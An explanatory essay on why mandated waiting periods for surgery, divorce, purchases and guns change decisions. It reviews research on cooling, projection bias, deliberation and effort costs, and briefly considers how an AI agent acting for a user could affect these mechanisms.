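# Why mandated waiting periods change decisions, and which of the reasons hold when AI drafts or carries out the decision

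## What a mandated delay is and the four ways it can work

A mandated delay, or waiting period, is a rule that sets a minimum time between two steps of a decision. Governments have written such rules for gun purchases, divorces, some medical procedures and many consumer sales. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study of how people make rules for others, notes that the stated aim is often to improve people's choices.

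In France, a woman who wants a surgeon to reshape her nose must first receive a detailed quote and an explanation of the operation, its risks and its possible complications. She must then wait at least 15 days before she can commit. She cannot shorten the wait by asking, according to *Reflection and withdrawal periods* (2024), a page on the French government's information site, Service-Public.fr. During the wait, the surgeon cannot take any payment or commitment from her except consultation fees, according to French Business Law's English version of the statute, *Article L6322-2 of the French Public Health Code*. After the 15 days, she can sign, go elsewhere or drop the idea.

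Suppose a patient drops her plan for an operation during a mandated wait. She may have first gone to the clinic in a bad week, after a break-up, and feel different now. She may have worked out what three weeks of bruising would mean for her job, or a friend may have told her about an operation that went wrong. Or she may never have got round to making the second appointment. In all four cases, the clinic's records would show only that she did not come back.

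### The timeline of a decision

Four moments matter in any decision of this kind: the person learns the options, she chooses, the consequences start, and her last chance to undo the choice passes. The last two can come in either order. A surgical patient can back out until the operation begins, so her last chance comes just before the consequences start. Someone who buys a coat online can still undo the purchase after the coat arrives.

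Lawmakers can put the delay in three places on this timeline. Under the French rule, the patient learns the options and must then wait before choosing.

A wait before delivery works differently, because the person chooses now and the consequences start later. For sterilizations in federally assisted US programs, *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations in force as of June 2026, requires the patient to give informed consent at least 30 days and no more than 180 days before the operation. The minimum drops to 72 hours in cases of premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery. The patient can change her mind throughout the wait. Shortly before operating, the physician must tell her that she will not lose any federal benefits if she decides against it, a duty the regulation ties to the physician's signature on the consent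 form. Maine's gun law also delays delivery. In many circumstances, a seller must wait 72 hours before delivering a firearm to its buyer, according to Judge Aframe's federal appeals court opinion (2026).

With a right to cancel, the choice takes effect at once and the person can undo it within a set time. Buyers in the European Union generally have 14 calendar days to withdraw from an online purchase without penalty, according to *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), a notice from ECC-Net, the network of European consumer centres. Since 19 June 2026, the website or app that took the order has also had to offer a clear way to withdraw. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, says the purpose is to make cancelling a purchase as easy as making one.

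In everyday language, "cooling-off period" can mean the fortnight after an online purchase, the weeks between filing for divorce and being divorced, or the three days before a gun changes hands. Researchers can blur these designs too. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) defines waiting periods as policies that separate information about a choice from the choice itself, which is a wait before choosing. But its leading real-world example is the delay between buying a gun and receiving it, which is a wait before delivery. Some of the mechanisms below can operate in one design but not in another, so a result about one kind of delay may not hold for another.

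### Four mechanisms

A person affected by anger, craving, fear, pain or arousal is in a hot state, and a person free of these is in a cold state. Cooling is the fading of a hot state over time. Cooling matters for decisions because people are bad at allowing for it. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gathered evidence that people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much. They expect to keep wanting roughly what they want now, an error the economists named projection bias. The hot-cold empathy gap is a broader term for any failure, while in one state, to foresee or understand what one wants and does in the other.

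In one of the experiments they review, Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some workers were due to get the snack straight after lunch, when they could expect to be full. Of these, 26 percent chose something unhealthy if they were full when asked, compared with 42 percent if they were hungry. Their hunger when asked affected their choice even though it had no bearing on how they would feel after lunch the following week. A delay can correct this sort of mistake by letting the person reconsider in a cold state, but only if the feeling fades within the time the law allows and the person actually looks at the choice again.

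Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, compared with everything later. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours, but when 1 April arrives, most people would put the work off and do eight hours later. Their preference changes because the first date has become today, not because they are angry or craving anything.

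A delay between choosing and delivery can counter present bias, because the consequences of every option then lie in the future and none gets extra weight at the moment of choosing. The French patient gets no such help, because her wait comes before she signs and the operation can follow directly. Imas and colleagues point out that standard models of how people trade off present and future, including most of those with present bias, predict that a wait before choosing will not change the choice unless people can bind themselves in advance. A right to cancel does not help at the moment of purchase either, since the coat still arrives as fast as the shop can send it. Present bias can also lead people to delay: an operation's pain and bill come early and its benefit comes later, so a present-biased patient would be more likely to keep putting it off.

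A wait also gives people time to think and time to learn. Deliberation is thinking through the consequences of a choice without new facts from outside. Imas and colleagues tested for it with online workers who had to split a set of tasks between two one-hour work periods, where putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. Workers who chose as soon as they had read the terms put all the work in the earlier period in 46 percent of choices, compared with 73 percent for workers who read the terms and then had to wait an hour. Another group also waited an hour but saw the terms only at the end, and they chose much as the people who had not waited did, so the wait changed choices only when people already knew their options. Because the online workers could have asked a friend for advice during that hour, the researchers ran a similar experiment in a laboratory where participants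 could not talk to one another. The effect was nearly as large.

A delay can work through learning, in which the person gets facts she did not have. Some of these facts are stored information, which already exists and can be looked up, such as another surgeon's price or how often patients need a second operation. Service-Public.fr tells consumers that a reflection period lets them gather this kind of information by reading the contract, questioning the professional and comparing offers. Other facts are arriving information, which comes into being only as time passes, such as how a spouse behaves over the next month. Only arriving information strictly needs a wait, because a person with good help could collect most stored information in an afternoon.

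A delay also adds effort to a decision, in trips, forms, money and attention, and this can change what people do without changing what they want. The American sterilization rule adds a good deal of effort. The patient must sign a consent form well ahead of the operation, and the consent is good for only 180 days. Someone whose operation slips past that limit has to sign again and wait at least another 30 days. A patient with doubts may give up at that point, but so may one who has no doubts and cannot get another day off work. This is awkward for anyone defending a delay, because when fewer people go ahead, those who dropped out may include many who knew what they wanted and still want it.

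### What each mechanism predicts

If all four mechanisms can end with the patient not coming back, we can't distinguish them by the final count of operations, divorces or sales. Counts from earlier steps are more useful. In *Projection Bias in Divorce*, a preliminary draft on South Korea's divorce waits, Lee (2010) worked out how added cost, unexpected information and projection bias would each change the number of couples who file for divorce and the number who complete one. The table below applies the same reasoning to any procedure that a person starts (by filing, signing or ordering) and can withdraw from before the end. The rows for present bias and deliberation are not in Lee's draft and follow from the definitions above. In the table, "good news" means news that favours leaving things as they are.

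| Mechanism | Do fewer people start? | Do more people withdraw midway? | What does the effect depend on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | No | Yes | Strong feeling at the start |
| Present bias | Yes, if the reward used to come at once | Little change | How soon the reward follows the choice |
| Deliberation | No | Yes | Knowing the options and thinking about them |
| Unexpected good news | No | Yes | New facts |
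| Effort cost | Yes, after a rush to start before the rule takes effect | Only if extra steps fall after the start | Extra trips, forms and time |

In the effort row, people can foresee the extra effort, so some never start, and others hurry to start before the rule applies. Cooling predicts that a wait won't discourage people from starting, because of projection bias. A furious spouse who expects to stay furious sees no reason why a few weeks' wait should change anything, and files anyway. According to Lee, merely knowing that a wait lies ahead does not correct the bias. Unexpected news cannot discourage anyone from starting, because nobody expects it. If people do expect to learn something useful during the wait, this prediction is less certain, and some might even start sooner to have the option open when the news comes.

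Present bias differs from the other rows because the wait affects whether people start, not whether they withdraw. A wait before delivery means that choosing no longer brings an immediate reward, so the people this affects never start. Those who do start chose knowing the reward would come later. It becomes more tempting as the date approaches, which gives them little reason to withdraw.

Cooling and unexpected good news both predict that as many people will start as before and that more will withdraw, and Lee concedes that these numbers alone cannot distinguish them. Deliberation, which the draft does not treat as a separate hypothesis, predicts the same pattern. Lee found that Korean filings held steady while divorces fell, a pattern that Wie and Kim (2015) also report in *Between Calm and Passion*. This result counts against effort cost as the main explanation but does not show what happened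 to couples during the wait.

To separate the mechanisms, a researcher needs something that changes one and leaves the others alone. Lee used the seasons, on the assumption that people are more emotionally vulnerable in the summer heat while news about a marriage arrives at the same rate all year. The idea is clever but depends heavily on that assumption, and a couple who spend an August holiday together may well learn more about each other than in an ordinary month. Laboratory experiments can isolate a mechanism better, since the experimenter decides whose options are immediately available, who is upset and who gets new facts, but the stakes are usually an hour's work or a snack.

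The way a delay works matters in practice, because the delay fails when something blocks the process it relies on. Many Korean courts, for example, shortened the divorce wait for couples who took counselling, often from three weeks to one. If the wait works by helping couples think and learn, shortening it for counselling makes sense. If it works by letting anger fade, the shorter wait takes away time couples need to calm down. The same question arises in the challenge to Maine's gun law. The *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) stresses that the law requires no investigation during the 72 hours, which leaves the state to defend the wait by its effect on the buyer's state of mind.

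An AI system that does part of the work can also stop a delay from working in one of these ways. Suppose the French patient uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions for someone, such as filing a form or making a purchase. In the first ten minutes it collects rival quotes and published complication rates. It books the second appointment and fills in the paperwork. This removes most of the effort, and she no longer needs two weeks to find the information. Her feelings about her nose will still fade at their own pace, so cooling could still work, provided the agent asks her again after the 15 days. If she told it on the first day to accept as soon as the law allows, the 15 days will pass without anyone reconsidering the choice.

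## Cooling: how strong feelings distort choices and how they fade

A mandated delay can work by cooling only if people misjudge their own strong feelings, since anyone who knew she would feel differently in a few days could postpone the decision herself. The delay also has to last until the distortion passes, and researchers know less about how many days that takes than about how feelings distort choices.

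### What a hot state does to a choice

People sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributed this to what he called visceral factors: hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug craving. These feel good or, more usually, bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants particular things. Tastes also shape what people want, but they change slowly, through experience and reflection, whereas hunger can come and go in an afternoon.

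As a visceral factor gets stronger, attention narrows to whatever would relieve it. Cocaine users have told researchers that during a binge they think about almost nothing but cocaine, and that food, sleep, money and the people they love stop mattering. Attention also narrows to the present, so a hungry person may take a poor meal now over a good one tomorrow, even if she will be just as hungry then. It narrows to the self too, which interrogators exploit by keeping prisoners hungry and awake until the prisoners betray their friends.

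The strength of a feeling affects what a law can do about it. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly goes home early. Someone sleepier stays in bed when she meant to get up, and at this middling strength people struggle with themselves and put the alarm clock across the room. When sleepiness is strongest, drivers fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. A mandated delay can slow down a furious spouse who files a petition but not one who throws a plate, because it can only help a person who is still making a decision and still going through the step that the law regulates.

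Salespeople rely on these feelings being short-lived. Loewenstein suggests that this is why high-pressure sellers push customers to buy immediately, telling them that someone else will snap up the car or that the deal on the stereo ends today. If a customer's enthusiasm lasted, the seller could let her go home and think about it.

It is less clear how far the distortion spreads. Loewenstein expected a hot state to affect only choices about related goods, so that a hungry person would choose between money now and money later much as anyone else would. But Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made people more impatient for money, apparently because the cues made the same delay feel longer. If feelings spill over like this, a wait could be useful for decisions unrelated to the source of the feeling, such as signing a loan on the day of a quarrel. Lawmakers would also find it harder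 to say which decisions need a wait.

### Why people don't correct for it

The hot-cold empathy gap runs in both directions. People in a hot state expect their wants to last, and when calm they fail to foresee how much a hot state will change them.

Childbirth gives a clear example of the cold-to-hot error. In a 1984 study that Loewenstein describes, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during the birth, and a majority preferred to do without. Most of them changed their minds once labour began and they were in pain, including women who had given birth before. Nobody switched before labour started, and Loewenstein takes this as evidence that present bias doesn't explain the reversals. If the women had cared more about the pain as it came closer, some of them should have wavered in the last weeks of pregnancy.

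Smokers make a similar mistake. According to *Hot-cold empathy gap*, a reference entry, Sayette and colleagues (2008) had some smokers predict in a hot state, and others in a cold one, how much they would value smoking at a second session. Only the cold group guessed too low. This may be why people trying to quit agree to meet friends for a drink, where they are likely to be offered a cigarette.

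Lawmakers who want people to cool off are worried about the hot-to-cold error. Smokers make the same error when they crave a cigarette, overestimating how much they will want one later (*Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*). Giordano and colleagues found it in heroin addicts who came to a clinic for buprenorphine, a maintenance drug similar to methadone. The addicts chose between extra buprenorphine and extra cash, to be received at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before their dose valued the extra drug almost twice as highly as those who chose just after it, according to Loewenstein and colleagues. Both groups faced the same wait, so the difference came from how they felt when they chose.

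Loewenstein thinks memory limits what people learn from having been hungry or furious. They remember what happened to them much better than what it felt like. When Morley asked people to recall a painful event, 59 percent could remember some aspect of the sensation, 41 percent could remember nothing of it, and none felt the pain again. The memory may weaken within a week. *The Empathy Gap*, a guide by the consultancy The Decision Lab and not a strong source, describes an experiment in which people said how much money they would want for enduring some pain. Those who had just felt a sample of the pain asked for more than those who had felt it a week earlier.

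Feedback does not seem to help much either. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people bidding for an object on behalf of buyers at first bid too low because they had not allowed for how attached the owners were to it. They learned to bid more over five rounds, but bid too low again when the experimenters brought out a different object of similar value.

People seem to know in a general way that strong feelings distort choices. They tell each other to count to ten before answering or never to shop on an empty stomach, and someone might make it a rule never to buy a car on the first visit to a dealer. These are private waiting periods, and a mandated delay imposes something similar on people who have no such rule or are too angry to follow the one they have.

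### A formula for the mistake

Loewenstein and colleagues turned projection bias into a formula:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the bias. At 0 the person predicts her future wants correctly, and at 1 she assumes she will always want what she wants now.

Suppose staying married is worth +20 to a spouse in ordinary times and −50 in anger, divorce is worth zero, and α is 0.5. After a bad quarrel, the spouse predicts that staying will be worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−50) = −15, which is worse than zero, and files for divorce. Once the spouse is calm, the present and future states are the same, so the formula gives +20 and the spouse withdraws the petition.

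A rough estimate from the office workers' snack choices suggests that an α of 0.5 is somewhat high. The share who chose something unhealthy was 26 percent among those who were full both times and 78 percent among those who were hungry both times, so a complete change in appetite shifted the share by 52 points. Among workers who were hungry but would be full, the share was 42 percent. That is 16 points above the 26 percent for workers who were full both times, which gives an α of about 0.3. Among workers who were full but would be hungry, the share was 56 percent, which is 22 points below the 78 percent for workers who were hungry both times and gives an α of about 0.4.

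An experiment with coffee mugs gives a similar figure. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave mugs to some people, who wanted $6.37 on average to part with them, while people without mugs would pay $1.85. The people without mugs guessed, on average, that the owners would charge $4.39, which implies an α of about 0.44. These conversions are rough, because they use a share of office workers or a guess about a stranger in place of one person's forecast of her own future. But in the divorce example, the angry spouse files at any α above about 0.29.

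The spouse can change course before calming down completely. With α at 0.5, staying looks as good as leaving once its value in the present mood has risen from −50 to −20. This takes about two and a half days if the mood's distance from normal halves every three days, and more than three weeks if it halves every month. A three-day wait would therefore be long enough in the first case but far too short in the second.

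Now suppose the marriage is worth −10 even in ordinary times. This spouse predicts −30 when angry and −10 when calm and wants a divorce either way, so the wait only postpones it. The wait could even cause a mistake if it ends during an affectionate fortnight, when staying feels like +40. The formula then gives +15, and the spouse withdraws a petition that was right. Reconsidering a decision improves it only if the person's mood is more typical the second time.

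Loewenstein and colleagues use the formula to explain why projection bias leads people to buy too much. A shopper with only one chance to buy a tent is as prone to buy it wrongly as to pass it up wrongly, depending on her mood that day. But most shoppers have many chances, and buying is harder to undo than not buying, so a single day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to cause a mistaken purchase. The same reasoning applies to a spouse who can file for divorce on any day. If one day in a hundred is bad enough to make someone file, and each day's mood is independent of the last, the chance of at least one such day in a year is about 97 percent. If the spouse also has to confirm the decision on a date some weeks later, he or she has to be in a similarly bad mood on that date as well.

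### Sexual arousal and its replications

The results of one of the most striking experiments on hot states have been hard to repeat. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) recruited 35 male students at Berkeley and gave each a laptop with a series of questions about sex. For 24 of them, the researchers could compare each man's answers in his normal state with his answers while aroused from masturbating, given at least a day apart. In the aroused session, the program accepted answers only while the man rated his arousal at 75 percent or more.

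The men answered on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". When they were aroused, their average answer rose from 53 to 77 on whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated, and from 41 to 69 on whether "just" kissing is frustrating. Arousal also made them more willing to behave badly to get sex and to have unsafe sex.

Twelve of the men answered the questions in a normal state, then aroused, then in a normal state again. Their two sets of normal answers did not differ significantly. The effect of arousal had apparently gone by the third session, so a day or so was enough for cooling. Recent arousal also did not change the men's predictions about themselves, which fits Loewenstein's view of memory. With only twelve men, though, the comparison could easily have missed a small difference.

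Later experiments have found weaker effects or none. In *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021) showed 140 men and women a film with six minutes of either sex or nature scenes. The two groups were about equally willing to engage in coercive sex and in what the researchers called experimental sex. But the sex scenes aroused people only moderately, to an average of 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 7, while the Berkeley students had to be highly aroused to answer at all. Among people who watched the sex scenes, willingness to be coercive was nearly 3 points out of 100 higher for each additional point of arousal. This suggests that the strength of the feeling matters, although people who become aroused easily may also differ in other ways.

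*Love on the Brain*, a thesis that tried to replicate the 2006 Berkeley study with 91 men and women, found a smaller effect of arousal. Imhoff and Schmidt note that some earlier experiments on arousal found no clear overall effect. Strong arousal probably changes what people say they would do, though by less than the Berkeley study reported, and mild arousal may change it very little. All of these experiments measured stated intentions rather than behavior.

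### Purchases that people reverse

Purchases give better evidence of behaviour, because buyers spend money and some later return what they bought. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examined catalogue orders of cold-weather items. Buyers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. The weather that day did not affect the item's quality, so these buyers had probably given the cold too much weight.

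The pattern also appears in much larger purchases. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) studied more than 40 million vehicle transactions in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*. People who bought a convertible during a warm spell traded it in much sooner than other convertible buyers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*. The researchers ruled out the possibility that people who already wanted a convertible had waited for a sunny day to buy one.

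The study closest to a legal waiting period, Chang, Huang and Wang's *Something in the Air* (2018), compared daily air pollution with sales of health insurance that buyers could cancel free of charge during a cooling-off period. People bought 7.2 percent more contracts on days when pollution was one standard deviation higher. When the air during the cooling-off period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day of the order, buyers were 4.0 percent more likely to cancel. A smoggy day or a clear week has little bearing on how much medical care a person will need over the life of a policy, so the buyers seem to have reacted to the air around them both when they bought and when they cancelled.

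These cancellations probably undid only a small part of the extra buying. If one buyer in ten normally cancels and the 4.0 percent is a proportional rise, cleaner air would lead to about 4 extra cancellations per 1,000 contracts. By comparison, about 67 of every 1,000 contracts sold on a smoggy day would not have been sold in normal air. This comparison is crude because the one-in-ten rate is made up, but the actual rate would have to be very high for the two numbers to match.

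People who bought insurance because of smog and cancelled when the sky cleared may have made a mistake. A later study by researchers in Hong Kong and Beijing covered nearly 2 million policies in about 260 Chinese cities. According to CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance?*, the study found that pollution led people who would eventually have bought critical illness insurance to buy it sooner, but did not raise the total number of policies. Media coverage of pollution's harms best explained the timing. *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase* (Chen, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also found that public information about pollution leads people to buy insurance by making them more aware of the risk and more worried about their health. On this reading, the smog reminded people of insurance they needed.

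The Hong Kong and Beijing researchers also surveyed more than 1,000 people and found no sign that residents expect future pollution to resemble today's, so they concluded that projection bias was unlikely to be the cause. But the survey does not test whether people misjudge how much they will want something later, which is the mistake the formula describes. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people correctly foresee how their circumstances will change. A man can know that the smog will lift by Tuesday and still overestimate how much he will care about insurance then.

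Attention is the other main candidate explanation, and it is hard to separate from projection bias in sales data. Chang and colleagues found the most support for a combination of the two. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, a working paper on household appliances, found that people buy more air conditioners on hot days and search less before they buy. It attributes both patterns to what comes to mind in hot weather. The distinction matters less for waiting periods than for other remedies, because a wait gives attention time to shift as well as feelings time to fade. If buyers are thinking only about the heat, a page that also shows running costs could help without a wait.

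A right to cancel can also help buyers by changing how sellers behave. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that returns are often costly for sellers, so the right would give them a reason to sell to people in an ordinary mood rather than whip up excitement. If sellers respond this way, the rule also protects buyers who never cancel, and the number of cancellations understates its effect.

### How long the feeling lasts

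A waiting period has a fixed length, but hot states vary widely in how long they last. Hunger ends when a person eats. The heroin addicts' craving for buprenorphine dropped as soon as they got their dose. The Berkeley students' arousal no longer had a measurable effect on their answers by the next normal session.

More serious feelings can change quickly too. Chochinov and colleagues measured the will to live in 168 cancer patients in hospital for end-of-life care. According to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary of the results, the patients' will to live fluctuated by an average of 30 percent over 12 hours and by more than 60 percent over 30 days. Acting at once on a request to die could therefore mean acting on the feelings of one unusually bad morning. But a single check a month later would also depend on the patient's mood that day, so asking several times would be more informative than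 waiting longer and asking once.

A waiting period is less likely to help with depression, because depression often lasts for months. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite evidence that depressed people project their present feelings onto the past as well as the future, so they cannot easily remember having felt better. In the formula, their α is close to 1, and a wait of three days or three weeks may barely change the feeling. Such a wait could still help someone in a short crisis within a longer depression, since much suicidal behaviour seems to follow an impulse or a fairly short period of misery.

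Useful feelings also fade. In a 1953 experiment, Janis and Feshbach gave people mildly, moderately or strongly frightening lectures about dental hygiene. Immediately afterwards, the more frightening the lecture, the more vigilant the listeners were. A week later, according to Loewenstein, the order had reversed, and the most frightening lecture had the least effect on behaviour. Someone who signs up for a health check after a frightening talk may drop out during a mandatory wait.

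### When waiting does not cool people down

A strong feeling fades during a waiting period only if nothing keeps bringing it back. Loewenstein argues that people find it hard to bring back physical pain by remembering it, but can bring back anger just by thinking about the insult. A spouse who spends three weeks going over the quarrel or rereading old messages may be as angry at the end as at the beginning. Loewenstein also thinks it likely that someone who cannot take revenge today will plan it for later, even if she knows in principle that her anger will probably fade. She can then carry out the plan after the anger has gone.

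Craving depends heavily on surroundings. Almost anything a person associates with a reward can trigger it, including a time of day or the colour of a room, and a small taste of the reward may be the strongest trigger of all. In Mischel's experiments, children could get a better treat by waiting for the experimenter to return, or ring a bell to stop waiting and get a worse one. They found it harder to wait when either treat was in front of them. They waited longer when they saw a photograph of the better treat instead of the treat itself.

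A forced break in gambling can put a player in much the same position as those children. If she spends a ten-minute break beside the machine, the lights, sounds and every other cue for craving are still there, and she knows that play will start again soon. Research on animals suggests that expecting an imminent reward produces a brain state much like hunger, so her craving could well grow during the break. A break that sent her home would remove most of the cues. But a longer wait is not always safer, because the person may spend all of it looking forward to the end.

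A decision can outlast the feeling that led to it because people get attached to what they already have. In another experiment with mugs, Loewenstein and Adler asked people to imagine owning a mug and name the lowest price they would sell it for. When the same people received the mug, they wanted significantly more. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that failing to foresee this attachment can lead buyers to overestimate how easily they can reverse a purchase, and that it makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer. A woman who orders a coat in a cold snap may think of the 14-day right to cancel as insurance. By the time the weather turns, the coat is hers, and sending it back feels like a loss. If the law had made her wait before ordering, she could have dropped the idea without giving anything up.

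This may partly explain why so few insurance buyers cancelled, though people grow attached to a policy less easily than to a mug. Inertia is at least as likely an explanation, because a buyer who does nothing keeps the policy. When the wait comes before the choice, a person who does nothing ends up without the purchase, so a comparison of the two kinds of delay has to account for people who never revisit the decision.

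### Rules written by calm people

Legislators are usually calm when they write waiting periods for people who are furious, frightened or in pain. Loewenstein argues that the empathy gap between two people is much like the one between a person and her future self. He sympathized with a friend's back trouble, for example, but the pain seemed barely real to him until he hurt his own back while gardening. People underestimate pressure on others in the same way. Even after learning that most participants in Milgram's experiments had given what they believed were powerful electric shocks, most people thought they themselves would have refused.

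Calm lawmakers could therefore make a wait too short because they underestimate how strong the feeling is, or rely on a printed warning that an angry person will not take in. They could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss what someone wants in a hot state. In a study by Slevin and colleagues, cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42 percent of people who had cancer. Healthy people who wrote a rule requiring a long period of reflection before such treatment might think they were protecting patients from desperation, even though the patients knew more about what three months were worth to someone in their position.

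The formula compares a prediction with how the person will actually feel later, so being calm does not by itself make a prediction right. An angry spouse goes wrong only because they will not be angry for most of the coming years. A patient whose pain will last has good reason to decide by how it feels now. For her, a cold state is unusual, and a choice she made before she fell ill may be the one to reconsider.

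## What divorce and gun waiting periods show about cooling

A person acting on strong emotion can do lasting damage in an afternoon by ending a marriage or buying a gun. South Korea and China have both imposed waits on couples who agree to divorce, and American states have adopted and repealed gun waits many times since 1970, so researchers can compare what people did with and without a wait. Divorce is easier to study because courts count both the couples who start a divorce and those who complete it. The gun studies mostly count deaths, which happen several steps after the buyer's decision and have many other causes.

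### South Korea: as many filings, fewer divorces

Until the mid-2000s, a South Korean couple who both wanted a divorce could file and be divorced the same day or the next. In March 2005, judges at the Seoul Family Court, the country's largest court for divorces, began making couples wait a week, and a year later they raised this to three weeks. Other courts set their own rules at different times, and by May 2008, 46 of the 54 courts that handle divorces had a waiting period. A national law followed in June 2008, requiring three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else. Judges could shorten or waive the wait in cases such as domestic violence.

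The staggered dates matter because Korean divorce rates were already falling from a 2003 peak, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the wait's effect. Lee compared each court's figures before and after it adopted a wait, adjusting for the trend over time.

If the extra effort put many couples off, fewer should have filed under the new rule. In Lee's 2010 draft, completed divorces fell by about 4.7 percent after a court's wait began, but filings showed no statistically significant fall. Filings had risen by nearly 4 percent in the two months before the wait began, so a few couples did hurry to avoid it. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee 2013), the published version, also reports significantly fewer divorces and no significant effect on filings.

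Some couples could also have avoided the wait by choosing where to file. They could file near their current home or at a court tied to either spouse's legal domicile, and one of these courts might have had no wait. If many couples had done this, filings at the courts with a wait would have dropped, but they didn't. It seems that most couples either didn't mind the wait or expected to want the divorce just as much at the end of it.

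The effect shrank over time. Divorces fell by about 11 percent in the month a court adopted the wait, about 4 percent over the following six months, and about 3 percent after that. Some of the early drop must be postponed divorces. A couple who file in late March under a three-week rule divorce in April, which lowers the March count even if neither spouse has doubts. The later 3 percent drop is therefore a better guide to how many couples stayed married.

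Postponement is a much bigger problem for the national rule, under which Lee found a fall of about 20 percent. The data end in December 2008, roughly six months after the rule took effect, and a couple with children who filed on the first day could not divorce until late September. If half of all couples have young children, filings arrive at a steady rate and nobody changes their mind, the six-month count would miss three months of divorces among couples with children and one month among the others. Delay alone would then reduce the count by a third.

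The real shortfall would be smaller, since most courts already had a wait and some couples divorce through a contested case instead of by agreement. But eight courts had no wait until the national rule arrived, and Lee's estimate for them was about 21 percent. Even if we leave out contested cases, which made up 22 percent of divorces in 2002, postponement alone would reduce divorces at these courts by about 26 percent. We therefore can't tell from the national figure whether three months cools more couples than three weeks.

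The local rules allow a cleaner comparison of waits of different lengths. Waits shorter than three weeks had no measurable effect, while three-week waits reduced divorces by about 4 percent. Serious marital anger may well take longer than a week to fade. However, the two estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same. A longer wait also gives couples more time to think, which could explain any difference.

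### Did the Korean couples cool off?

Steady filings are consistent with cooling, deliberation or good news, and Lee's comparison of the seasons is weak evidence for cooling. The effect on divorces was largest in August, the hottest and most uncomfortable month, and Lee found no significant effect from November to March. But the estimate for October was larger than the one for July, which the heat does not explain. The difference between the August and January estimates is also only about 1.3 times its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, so it could easily be luck.

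Wie and Kim found a more persuasive pattern. They estimate that the wait produced a lasting drop of about 9 percent in completed divorces, and that more couples cancelled their filings. The wait did not affect couples who had lived apart before filing or those with what the researchers call conclusive causes to divorce. This makes sense if the wait works by letting anger fade, because a couple who have been separated for months have already had time to cool off.

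They have also had months to think and to find out what living apart is like, so a wait that worked through deliberation or learning would do as little for them as one that worked through cooling. Couples with a conclusive cause might also be so far from indifferent between divorcing and staying married that a few weeks' delay couldn't change their decision by any mechanism. The Korean results are good evidence that between 3 and 9 percent of divorces happened because couples could finish them so quickly. Cooling is a plausible reason and best fits how quickly the effect appears, but nobody measured how angry the couples were at the start or end of the wait.

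The divorce counts also don't show whether the couples who stayed together were better off. Some spouses who withdrew will have corrected a mistake made in anger, but others may have withdrawn because their partner was briefly charming or threatened them.

### China: a fall of 72 percent in one quarter

China's national waiting period for divorce began on 1 January 2021. A couple who agree to divorce apply at a registration office, and either spouse can withdraw the application for 30 days. Both must then return in person within the next 30 days to get the divorce certificate, or the application lapses. Registered divorces fell 72 percent from the last quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021.

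If cooling had caused the whole fall, nearly three in four Chinese divorces would have been impulsive, compared with fewer than one in ten in Korea. Most of the fall probably has other causes. Couples considering divorce in late 2020 knew the rule was coming and had reason to apply before New Year. This raised the count for the last quarter of 2020 and lowered it for the first quarter of 2021, which exaggerated the fall between them. Under the new rule, nobody who applied in January could finish until the very end of the month.

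A made-up example shows how much these two effects can lower the divorce count. Suppose that 100 couples a month want a divorce, and that 60 couples who would have applied in early 2021 do so in the last quarter of 2020 instead. That quarter has 360 divorces. In the next quarter, 240 couples apply, or 80 a month, and each returns for the certificate about 45 days after applying, in the middle of the window. Only the 120 couples who applied in the first half of the quarter finish before it ends. The count falls by 67 percent from one quarter to the next, even though every couple still gets divorced.

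The rule also changed what happens to couples who do nothing. Before 2021, a couple could divorce in one visit, but now they stay married unless both spouses act again within a set month. Some couples who miss the window have made up. Others may be arguing about who keeps the flat, or one spouse may work in another province and can't get the day off. The application lapses in all these cases, so they look the same in a count of divorce certificates.

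Either spouse can also end the application alone. If a wife still wants the divorce after 30 days but her husband withdraws, she would have to go to court or start again. The law has then given him a veto without cooling either of them, and a spouse can use that veto to bargain or to keep a frightened partner in the marriage.

To separate these effects, researchers would need further counts of applications before and after the rule, applications that couples actively withdrew, and couples who never returned. They would also need to count divorces for at least a year or two, so that postponed divorces had time to happen. Lee had at least the filings, so the Korean effect, though much smaller, is better evidence about cooling than the Chinese one.

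### How many deaths do gun waits prevent?

American gun waiting periods usually last two to seven days and fall between purchase and delivery. Such a delay can prevent a death even if the buyer never reconsiders the purchase, because someone who buys a gun in a crisis on Monday may be out of danger by the time they collect it on Friday. A divorce waiting period, by contrast, has no lasting effect unless at least one spouse does something different when it ends.

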